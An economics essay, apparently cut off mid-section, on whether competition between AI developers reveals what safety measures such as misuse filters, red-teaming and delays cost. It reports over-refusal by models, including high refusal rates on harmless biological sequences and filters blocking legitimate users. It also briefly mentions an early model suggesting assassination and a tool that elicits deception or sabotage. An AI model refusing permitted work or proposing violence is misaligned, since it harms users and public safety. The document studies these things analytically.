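# Market competition as a way of discovering what AI safety measures cost

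## What a safety measure costs and what a market can reveal about it

Price discovery is the process by which trade and rivalry bring out information about costs and values that no one fully had beforehand. At a fish auction, for example, the bidding reveals what the morning's catch will fetch, which no one in the hall knew when it began. Economists since Friedrich Hayek have applied the same idea to methods of production. When several firms make a product in different ways, their results show which methods are cheap, sometimes including one that the other firms had dismissed as ruinously expensive.

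Competition between AI companies may reveal what safety measures cost. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models and sell them to much the same customers. They disagree about which precautions they can afford. If one of them takes a precaution that the others call too expensive, and its business survives, the others learn something about the real cost. Learning the cost is separate from taking the precaution. Every firm may know that a precaution is cheap and still go without it, because the harm falls on somebody else. Competition may also push all of them towards more safety without anyone finding out what it cost.

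### Kinds of safety measure

A safety measure is anything a developer does to make harm from its AI less likely or less severe. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the danger depends heavily on such choices. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several dozen practices, most of which fall into a few kinds.

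Developers do some of the work before release. They red-team the model, which means that people play the attacker and try, for instance, to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. They also leave dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data, and they train the model to refuse harmful requests.

Other measures operate while customers use the model. A misuse filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that reads requests and answers and blocks those about, say, building a bomb. Access controls limit the riskiest abilities to users the developer has vetted, such as professional security testers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. It can run in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it from affecting anything outside it.

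Security for model weights protects the files of numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter. One example is central control over which outside software staff may install. A developer can also hold back a finished model for a month of further tests.

### The four parts of the cost

Staff and computing power are the most visible costs of a safety measure. Some of this spending happens once, as when engineers build a filter or specialists spend weeks attacking a model. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an account from inside OpenAI in the early days of ChatGPT, puts the cost of making InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT trained to follow instructions, at very roughly 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the underlying model. Most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.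 Other spending grows with use, such as the computing power needed to run a filter on every request.

The cost of running a filter also depends on the hardware available at the time. The chip startup Exstill has designed a processor for the kind of small models that serve as filters. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that it would return a verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia chip. Exstill has not yet made the chip and has an interest in the comparison, but filter costs would still change with hardware even if the estimate were wrong.

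Safety measures can also make a model less useful. A filter that blocks bomb-makers will sometimes block a chemistry teacher, and the checks may slow down answers. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A less obvious drawback is that monitoring may involve storing customers' data. Anthropic at first required business customers to let it store their data so that it could monitor for misuse. Some disliked this, and Anthropic then introduced a system that monitors without storing the data.

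How much a filter reduces a model's usefulness depends partly on the threshold of suspicion its designers set for blocking. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users, such as teachers. Retraining can improve this tradeoff. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters against attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, describes preliminary experiments that reduced false alarms by finding the harmless topics that an earlier version blocked too often and retraining the filter on them.

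*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes converting lost performance into money by counting the extra computing power needed to bring the safer model back up to its old standard. If the developer must generate two answers every time and keep the better one, the loss is 100%. If it must generate four answers on a tenth of all tasks, the essay puts the loss at 40%, but by its own definition the figure should be 30%, because the developer would have generated one of the four anyway. The loss can also be negative. On average, human judges preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because the larger model had not been trained to be helpful.

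Delay is the third part of the cost. A developer that waits forgoes the sales it would have made in the meantime and may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei called the delay very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

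The last cost is the loss of customers to rivals. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. The products differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not be the reason. But a business that uses a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a 10% handicap might be prohibitive in such a market. Developers act as if refusals matter to customers. Axios reported that, after complaints, Anthropic cut the rate at which its safeguards interrupted medical and biology questions by 85%.

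Researchers often call such costs an alignment tax, meaning the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make an AI system behave as intended. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* points out that the word "tax" is slightly misleading, because the cost may consist entirely of developers' time or a weaker model rather than money. The alignment tax is narrower than the total cost of safety. For example, guarding model weights against theft is a safety measure, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour and so adds nothing to the alignment tax.

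### Resource cost, unilateral cost and joint cost

The four parts combine into three different totals, and much of the confusion about what safety costs comes from people quoting one total as if it were another.

The resource cost of a measure is the staff, computing power and lost usefulness that it uses up, whoever adopts it. The unilateral cost is everything a developer loses by adopting the measure when its rivals do not, including the customers who move to them. The joint cost is what developers lose in total when all of them adopt it. Let *R* stand for one developer's resource cost, *D* for the sales that a delay costs it, and *M* for its lost profit on customers who move to rivals. Then

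unilateral cost = *R* + *D* + *M*

joint cost = the sum of *R* + *D* over all developers.

The second line omits *M* because customers who leave one developer go to another, and if every developer in the group adopts the measure, customers have little reason to switch. Some may still give up on AI or go to a developer outside the group, in which case part of *M* comes back. Customers who stay with a less useful product belong in *R*. Those who leave belong only in *M*, because counting them in both would overstate the cost.

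Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, makes a similar division. One column lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another lists what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an earlier version presented some of those recommendations as unilateral commitments.

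### Price, cost and willingness to pay

Price is what a buyer pays, cost is what the seller gives up to supply the product, and willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a stated improvement in safety. In a sale, the price normally lies somewhere between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. Competition among sellers tends to push it down towards cost, but it can stay above cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That leaves roughly $1.85 billion between what customers paid and what the company counted as operating costs. A firm in that position can absorb the cost of a new safety measure for some time without changing its prices, and a firm with patient investors can even sell below cost.

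A market might reveal what a measure costs to supply, what buyers would pay for it, or how large a risk it guards against, and the evidence for each is different.

Supply cost is what sellers spend to provide a safety measure. The best evidence of it comes from several firms that provide the same measure, face pressure to do so cheaply, and charge enough to stay in business. If a firm has run a filter for years and still makes a profit without outside money, the filter costs less than the profit the firm would otherwise have made.

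Buyers' choices can show how much they are willing to pay for safety. Suppose two models differ only in safety and price, and the safer one costs 20 cents more. Every buyer who knowingly chooses it values the extra safety at 20 cents or more. If 60% of buyers choose it at that price gap, and only 25% do when the gap widens to 50 cents, then 35% of all buyers value the extra safety at between 20 and 50 cents. A single price gap shows only how many buyers value the safety at that amount or more, so the gap has to vary to show the full range of values. Buyers also have to be able to tell which model is safer.

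Neither the cost of a safety measure nor the price buyers pay for it measures the risk. A filter uses the same electricity whether the attack it blocks would have come once a year or once in ten thousand years. Buyers pay according to how large they believe the risk is, and mostly to protect themselves. Much of the harm from AI is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so does not enter the price. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that produces sexual images of real people without their consent. The victim neither bought nor sold anything. A market can reveal the size of a risk only if a participant loses money when the harm occurs, and that participant is usually an insurer. An insurer that charges $100,000 a year to cover a loss of $10 million must expect that loss less than once in a hundred years, or it would lose money on average.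 The premium still reflects only the insurer's estimate, and it covers only the losses named in the policy.

### A filter and its price

Developers rarely sell safety measures such as red-teaming separately, so an outsider has to infer their price by comparing two products, a careful firm with a careless one, or the premiums an insurer charges with and without some precaution. House prices can reveal the value of a sea view in the same way, provided the houses are otherwise alike. AI products usually differ in other ways too. The Anthropic update that reduced refusals in September 2026 also addressed complaints about cost and data storage, so a customer who came back that month might have done so because of any of the three changes.

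An invented example shows how far the inference can go. A developer sells a model at $10 per million tokens, a token being a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. It adds a misuse filter that raises running costs by 5% and wrongly refuses 1 request in 200. The price then goes up to $10.20. At least three different histories lead to that figure:

| Running cost before the filter | Cost of the filter (5%) | Amount added to the price | Other changes | New price |
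|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 | none | $10.20 |
| $8.00 | $0.40 | $0.20 | none | $10.20 |
| $6.00 | $0.30 | $0.30 | cheaper chips, −$0.10 | $10.20 |

An outsider sees only the last column. If the developer has published the 5% figure and was not selling below its running cost to begin with, the outsider can work out that running costs were at most $10, so the filter's computing cost is at most 50 cents per million tokens. That ceiling is useful if a rival has been saying that such a filter would double its costs. It doesn't include the salaries of the people who built the filter, which the developer may recover over several years or never. The ceiling would be the same if the price had stayed at $10, so an unchanged price would not show that the filter was free.

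The price does not clearly reflect wrongly refused requests. A buyer who gets $30 worth of work out of a million tokens loses half a percent of it, or 15 cents. The loss is 10 cents if the developer does not charge for requests it refuses. In the first row of the table, the 15 cents is three quarters of the computing cost. Refusals may also be spread unevenly among customers. An average of one request in 200 could mean one in three for a biologist and none for a novelist. In the tests for *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of how to screen AI-designed biological sequences for danger, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%.

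A better experiment would be to sell the same model with and without the filter at the same time. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its filters. If the developer in the example offered vetted laboratories an unfiltered version for $11 per million tokens and the filtered one for $10.20, the choice of some laboratories to buy the unfiltered version would show that the filter was costing them at least 80 cents per million tokens in lost work. It would not show what the filter cost anybody else. None of these prices measures risk, since they would be the same whether the filter had stopped a hundred attacks or none.

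### Who wants to know

A rival deciding whether to copy the measure cares most about the unilateral cost. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that it will often lack the information to tell whether a competitor has such a safeguard.

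To decide whether to require a measure of every firm, regulators need to compare its joint cost with the harm it would prevent. Multiplying one firm's unilateral cost by the number of firms would overstate the joint cost, because it would include customers lost to competitors who, under a common rule, would have to adopt the measure too. Regulators also have trouble estimating the joint cost because developers keep much of what they know about their own systems to themselves.

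A buyer choosing between two models mainly needs to know how often each one wrongly refuses requests in the buyer's line of work, and roughly how a failure would affect its business. The cost of the filter hardly matters to an insurer. To set a premium and decide whether to require a filter as a condition of cover, the insurer needs to know how often the harm would happen with and without one.

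## The argument that competition uncovers the cost of safety

The idea that competition uncovers costs comes from a dispute about central planning. In the 1930s the socialist economists Oskar Lange and H. D. Dickinson proposed that a planning board should set the prices of machines and materials, and that factory managers should produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. Hayek (1948), in *Individualism and Economic Order*, objected that this treated the cheapest method as a known fact. Somebody has to discover it, and rediscover it as conditions change, sometimes almost daily. Often that person is an outsider who does not run an existing plant. In a competitive industry, the outsider can set up at their own risk and undercut the established firms. Under the planning board, they would have to persuade officials that their method was cheaper before they could prove it in practice.

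The board would also struggle to check what managers reported, because it needed to know what a manager might have spent, and an audit could establish only actual spending. Hayek therefore expected managers to care more about always being able to justify a decision than about being right. A regulator that asks AI developers what a precaution would cost faces a similar difficulty.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) uses the example of tin to explain how prices spread information. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply fails, the price rises and people who use tin economise or switch to substitutes. Few of them know which event raised the price, and they don't need to know. The example applies only partly to AI safety, because a misuse filter usually has no price of its own. Hayek's passage about newcomers with cheaper methods is more useful here.

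*Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English version of a 1968 lecture, makes the general claim that competition between firms brings out facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. It compares this to races and examinations, which people hold only because they don't know beforehand who will do best. Competition is worth having only where nobody can predict the result, and it works partly by disappointing people. A firm disappoints its rivals in this way when it prospers while taking a precaution thought to be ruinous.

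### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows in advance what a safety measure will cost.
2. Firms that do not want to adopt the measure have reason to overstate its cost.
3. Rival firms try different approaches, and at least one of them adopts the measure.
4. If that firm stays in business, the measure is affordable.
5. Other firms and regulators see the result and correct their estimates.

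Therefore competition uncovers the cost of the measure. No AI company or economist seems to have published this argument in full, although several people have defended parts of it.

Premise 1 is true of some costs and false of others. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates what a developer would spend on testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking infrastructure. It puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company that has to pay higher salaries. Training GPT-6, then still to come, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about 0.03% to 0.1%. But the essay also cites people working at AI companies, who said that most of the burden would lie in things like complexity and personnel. An outsider can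 estimate a testing team's budget fairly well, but it is much harder to predict how far the tests will complicate everyone else's work. A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, doubts whether the proposed requirements, including red-teaming, are useful.

Premise 2 is plausible because a developer that opposes a rule benefits if legislators think it is expensive, and the developer holds most of the cost figures. Supporters of the rule have the opposite incentive. But the argument would work without this premise. A firm that has never tried a measure may be honestly mistaken about its cost, and a rival's success would correct that mistake too. Honda, for example, built an engine that met exhaust limits larger carmakers had called unattainable.

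Premise 3 requires companies to try different safety designs. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If all of them run much the same filter, their results can't show what a different design would cost. Hayek's outsider also has trouble entering an industry where one training run costs billions of dollars. Entering with a component is easier, as the startup Exstill hopes to do with its processor for filters.

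Variety in how firms apply a safety measure matters because the choice can change the cost enormously. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that a developer could reserve an expensive treatment for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a risk of catastrophe. This is a reply to the usual objection that competitors without expensive safety measures will undercut any firm that pays for them. If the treatment makes a task ten times as expensive, applying it to every task raises costs by 900%, while applying it to one task in a hundred raises them by 9%. The saving depends on being able to pick out the dangerous tasks reliably. If every firm that tried the treatment applied it to everything, observers would wrongly conclude that it was too expensive to use.

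Premise 4 is the weakest. Let *S* be the largest loss that the firm could absorb. If the firm survives, its unilateral cost (resource cost *R*, delay *D* and loss to rivals *M*) was no greater than *S*:

*R* + *D* + *M* ≤ *S*.

As long as the measure did not attract customers, *M* is zero or more, so *R* + *D* cannot exceed *S* either. *S* is therefore an upper limit on what the measure would cost the firm if everyone adopted it, but the limit may be very loose. Anthropic's surplus of roughly $1.85 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have covered a filter whether it cost $1 million or $1 billion that quarter.

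If the measure does attract customers, *M* is negative and even the loose limit fails. For example, a filter might cost a developer $50 million a year and bring in $60 million of extra profit from banks that want a careful supplier, leaving the developer $10 million better off. Once its rivals install the same filter, the banks have no reason to prefer it, so the developer loses the extra profit but still pays the $50 million. Its earlier gain showed only that a developer could afford the filter while no rival had one.

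A firm's failure is even harder to interpret. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model*, a proposal for an industry body with power over its members, describes how a developer that invests more in safety can release its models later, lose customers, and perhaps lose the investors who pay for its computing power. Such a firm could fail because of a measure that would have cost little had its rivals adopted it too. Economists study this situation with models of races, such as the one in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

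As for premise 5, a developer that finds a cheap way of making its models safer may prefer to keep it secret. Even if the developer publishes it, the firms that most need it may not use it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that cautious developers will adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. It gives an example of caution already hurting a developer's business, in which the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and so prevented federal contractors from using its products. This argument is compatible with premise 5, because cautious and reckless firms may both know exactly what a measure costs even if only the cautious ones want it.

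### The race to the top

Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top" is the closest any AI company has come to making this argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the 2026 edition of its safety framework, says the company had hoped the original policy would encourage others to introduce similar ones. In such a race, companies have an incentive to "improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". According to Amodei, if a company can "do well on safety without sacrificing competitiveness", then "the gravitational pull you exert is so great" that others have an incentive to follow. This pull comes from regulation, prospective employees and, sometimes, customers.

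This is mainly a theory of incentives. A rival might publish a safety policy because its engineers were threatening to leave for Anthropic, without learning what the policy cost. But Amodei's version includes part of the discovery argument, because the first company has to show that safety and commercial success are compatible.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, comes closer to this argument. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap, practical safety measures that other companies might adopt, and by trying out policies that regulators could later make compulsory. The interviewer, Wiblin, quotes him in a summary as saying that a company that makes the right choices can pay "very small amounts" of safety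 tax for "very big safety benefits". Anthropic expressed a similar hope in an earlier version of its policy, that it would serve as a prototype for other companies and inform regulators about good practice. These statements cover most of premises 4 and 5, but they treat low cost as something for engineers to achieve, whereas Hayek's argument treats it as something competition reveals.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition helps uncover methods of making AI safer, rather than what those methods cost. He borrows from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky the idea that nobody knows beforehand what will make people safer, so society has to search for it. He thinks competition to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better tools for that search. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that draws a model into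 long, realistic conversations and tries to elicit deception or sabotage. Another model then scores the result. Misbehaviour on this test fell sharply at Anthropic during 2025, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress, but Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether". Although models improved while companies were competing, the scores can't show how much of the improvement was due to competition, or what it cost.

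The race to the top has a mixed record. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and GovAI notes that these have served as a foundation for regulation, including in California. In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (April 2025), Steven Adler, who writes the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, accepts that competition can fix problems that annoy customers. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had both proved untrustworthy in some respects, and a fix by either company would put pressure on the other. But he argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every company acts safely. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Adler therefore wants minimum standards that bind every developer. Bores also argues for minimum standards in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race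 to the bottom*, and points to the ones New York has for cybersecurity.

Ignorance of the cost can hardly explain Meta's 17-month delay, unless Meta was worried about the cost of keeping the promises in a safety framework. Writing one costs very little compared with training a model, and Anthropic's example was public. Meta probably saw no pressing reason to publish one. In that case, competition had made the cost of a framework clear enough, but that still had not led Meta to adopt one.

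Anthropic loosened its safety commitments in February 2026. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* quotes the company as saying that it no longer "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy had always said the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. GovAI thinks it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments only on paper, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. The episode shows that a company that wanted the commitments to work found the cost of keeping some of them unilaterally too high, but it shows almost nothing about how much staff time or computing power they would have used.

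### Measures that pay for themselves

Some safety measures spread without a race to the top because they are profitable. Some writers call them alignment windfalls, meaning investments that a company expects to improve both its AI's behaviour and its profits within three to twelve months. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 trained purely to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI would have struggled to sell that version to schools and banks.

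*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* observes that virtually all the leading developers now use this technique, or a variant in which an AI does the rating, because they could not compete without it. The essay predicts that early investment will also lower the cost of other measures, as it did for solar power, which fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI safety, because the good behaviour of an AI model has no standard unit like the watt, which let buyers and investors follow the fall in solar power's cost from year to year.

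Competition should be very good at finding safety measures that raise profits, since the firm that finds one earns more and its rivals notice. For the same reason, firms will search hardest among the measures that also please customers. The low cost of those measures is no evidence about the cost of others, such as guarding model weights or holding back a finished model.

Even if alignment work makes models more useful today, safety won't necessarily be easy later. A comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. One is how much today's alignment work reduces a model's usefulness, which can be a negative number. The other is how much harder it would be to build a safe version of a far more powerful AI than a dangerous one. That difference could be very large even if no current technique made models less useful.

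A more hostile account, *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI's abilities over the past decade, and so helped the three leading companies towards human-level AI in the name of safety. If so, part of the profit from these windfalls came from making AI more powerful and possibly more dangerous, and a firm's accounts would show the profit but not the danger.

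### Objections from economics

Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, raises the same problem about markets in general. He distinguishes knowledge of the current situation, such as which plans can succeed given what is scarce, from knowledge of new technology. Hayek expressly set technology aside in the 1968 lecture. Witt thinks this made competition look better than it is, because nobody can foresee all the effects of a new product. His example is chlorofluorocarbons, cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and hair spray. They had been in use around the world for years before anyone discovered that they were destroying the ozone layer.

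Governments usually tax harm to outsiders or make firms buy permits for it. But as Witt puts it, "what cannot be predicted cannot be taxed, traded, or prohibited". Leaving innovators free therefore exposes other people to unknown damage, and guaranteeing protection would require forbidding the more radical innovations. Witt sees no way for a defender of free markets to resolve this conflict by appealing to the limits of knowledge, and would let voters decide how much risk to accept.

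His criticism fits the lecture better than it fits Hayek's work as a whole, since the earlier passage about newcomers with cheaper methods is about technique. It also does not refute the five premises. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons knew quite accurately what the gases cost to produce, and AI developers could likewise learn what a filter costs without knowing what damage it prevents. The objection does refute the stronger conclusion that a precaution must be wasteful if the firms without it do better. It is weaker for harms that developers can already name, such as help with building a bomb, which governments can prohibit or penalise in advance.

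Hayek himself admitted another difficulty in the lecture: nobody can test the theory of competition in the cases where it matters. To check whether competition has found all the relevant facts, an observer would have to know them already, and then there would be no need for competition. If ten developers try misuse filters and the cheapest adds 2% to running costs, nobody can tell whether a filter that adds only 0.5% was possible.

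He replied that we should judge a market "from the bottom up", by comparing it with the other methods available and not with an ideal that no known method could reach. He thought the history of civilisation showed that competition was the better method, but that claim is too broad to help much with filters. We can still apply his standard on a small scale. If developers predicted that a filter would add 20% to running costs, and a rival later runs one that adds 2%, then competition has improved on the prediction, whether or not 2% is the lowest possible figure. Regulators can also compare the costs of several firms, a method called yardstick competition.

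Laboratory experiments offer a partial answer too. Smith (2015), in *Discovery processes, science, and ‘knowledge–how’*, looks back on a line of research that began with auctions in the 1960s. In a typical experiment, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what it costs. The participants call out bids and offers, and prices usually settle near the level that the experimenter can calculate from all the values and costs, which no trader has seen in full. Hayek had allowed for tests of this sort but thought they would be of little interest, because somebody knows the answer beforehand. That seems too dismissive, since seeing a method work where we can check it gives us more reason to trust it elsewhere. However, AI developers are in a different position from these traders, who exchange identical units over many rounds and find out at once whether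 they have made or lost money.

### Six conditions

Competition can reveal what a safety measure costs to supply only if several firms try it, their results become visible, and observers can separate that cost from the effect of losing customers to rivals. Three further conditions determine whether anyone also learns what safety is worth and whether firms have reason to act on what they learn.

1. Several firms try the measure. A single trial shows what it cost one firm, with its own staff, customers and mistakes. Hayek remarked in 1945 that businesses with the same technical facilities can produce at very different costs, and there is no reason to expect AI companies to be an exception. More trials also make it likelier that somebody hits on a cheap version.

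2. The results become visible. Other people need to know what the firm spent, how often it refused legitimate requests and how long it delayed a release. Since neither its prices nor its survival reveals these figures, the firm has to publish them, or an auditor has to.

3. Observers can separate the loss to rivals from the resource cost. Otherwise they will mistake a measure that drove customers to less careful competitors for one that is expensive in itself. The separation is easiest when all the competitors adopt the measure at about the same time.

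4. Buyers can recognise safety. Otherwise their choices show nothing about what they would pay for it. A careful firm whose customers can't tell that it is careful also earns nothing extra for its trouble, which leaves fewer firms willing to make the trial.

5. Those who decide on the measure bear the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that pays for none of the damage may learn, quite correctly, that a filter adds 1% to its costs, and conclude that it would save 1% by switching the filter off.

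6. Failures are frequent enough to learn from. Suppose that doing without some precaution brings a 2% chance of disaster each year. A firm that drops the precaution then has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years unharmed. Throughout that time its rivals would see a competitor that had saved money and come to no harm.

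## What AI developers' own safety measures have cost

Developers have documented the computing cost of misuse filters better than their other safety costs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its filter added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, and in 2026 that a new version added about 1%. Most other published figures are rougher or cover only part of the cost.

### Training a model to behave

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human feedback and found that it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. This kind of loss is called the alignment tax. OpenAI recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. Later researchers found the same pattern in other models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough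 study of the alignment tax. The remedy that worked best for them was model merging, which blends the model's parameters from before and after the training.

Researchers now usually state the tax as a difference in test scores:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after it.

The two papers use different baselines to measure the safety tax, which is the performance a model loses through safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the raw model, which has only learned to predict text. *SAVeR²* (2026) studies reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and starts from the reasoning model just before safety training. A raw model follows instructions badly, so later training can raise its scores for reasons unrelated to safety, and that gain may hide a real loss. *SAVeR²* avoids this problem but records any improvement as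 a tax of zero rather than a negative tax.

The same alignment method can reduce one model's performance far more than another's. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increased the strength of alignment in two small open models and tested them on school maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.2 to 65.5, almost 17 points, while Llama 3.1-8B's fell by only 2.3. Both models improved on a test of whether they repeat popular falsehoods, by 4.7 and 6.8 points. The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is fair for Llama but not for Qwen.

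*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of the safety tax in reasoning models to safety examples written in a style unlike the model's own. Rewriting one set of these examples in the model's style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the originals. Ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests effectively, so developers may be able to avoid part of the tax by using less data.

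Researchers still disagree about whether some tax is unavoidable. The 2025 survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes, and found that a slight loss persisted after the remedies it reviewed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss. That approach is better because tests should determine whether there is a loss, and the survey's definition assumes one. A drop of 17 points on school maths also doesn't measure the cost in money, and results from small open models may not apply to the much larger ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

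### Misuse filters

Anthropic built two versions of its 2025 filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which was too much for commercial use. The second version used a smaller model, more detailed descriptions of harmless topics and a different threshold for blocking. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

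Anthropic made these measurements itself. It estimated the computing cost from the cost of input and output tokens on a sample of real requests, assuming an efficient setup. It measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations, so the increase of 0.38 percentage points amounted to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was not statistically significant. That figure also applies to a filter that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider rules, which included biological and nuclear weapons, the improved method gave false alarms on about 1.74% of traffic.

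Anthropic's researchers thought that these costs limited the filter's commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how they reduced the costs. They first replaced the old system's two filters, one for requests and one for answers, with a single filter that reads both together. This gave better protection but used 50% more computing power.

They then put a cheaper filter, about a third of the size, in front of the main one. It checks everything and passes the most suspicious tenth to the main filter. Because it does not refuse anything by itself, it can flag material readily without annoying customers. Together with a newer main filter and better engineering, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

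For the final version they replaced the front filter with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the AI model already produces while it writes an answer. In their worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and even a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the main filter. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows:

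| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computing cost fell by more than 96%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final design would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The original 23.7% was for a smaller model, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a larger model, so the table is more reliable evidence than a comparison of these two percentages. Both comparisons show a fall of about the same size.

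Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but it measured the two figures in different years, on different models and with different samples. In the table, the old design's rate is 0.073%, so the drop is only about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, when the filter ran in the background without blocking anyone, and it probably includes some requests that the filter was right to flag.

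None of these figures includes the salaries of the 29 people who wrote the 2026 paper. Even so, a legislator who asked how much such a filter adds to computing costs would have been told about a quarter in early 2025 and about 1% a year later. Anthropic found the saving because it had to run the filter on its own commercial traffic. Competition may have had little to do with this, since a company without competitors would also want a lower computing bill.

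Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that checking every request with a comparable model could double the cost of the service. They trained a probe to detect requests for help with hacking and sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though some of the error estimates have wide margins. Training a probe on long documents would have cost more than ten times as much as training it on short ones, so they designed one that works on long documents after training on short ones. They also cite earlier work by Anthropic, a rival developer, as evidence that probes are cost-effective.

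OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever its Astra model uses outside tools on a customer's behalf. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, OpenAI calls the computing cost significant, which could mean 2% or 20%.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

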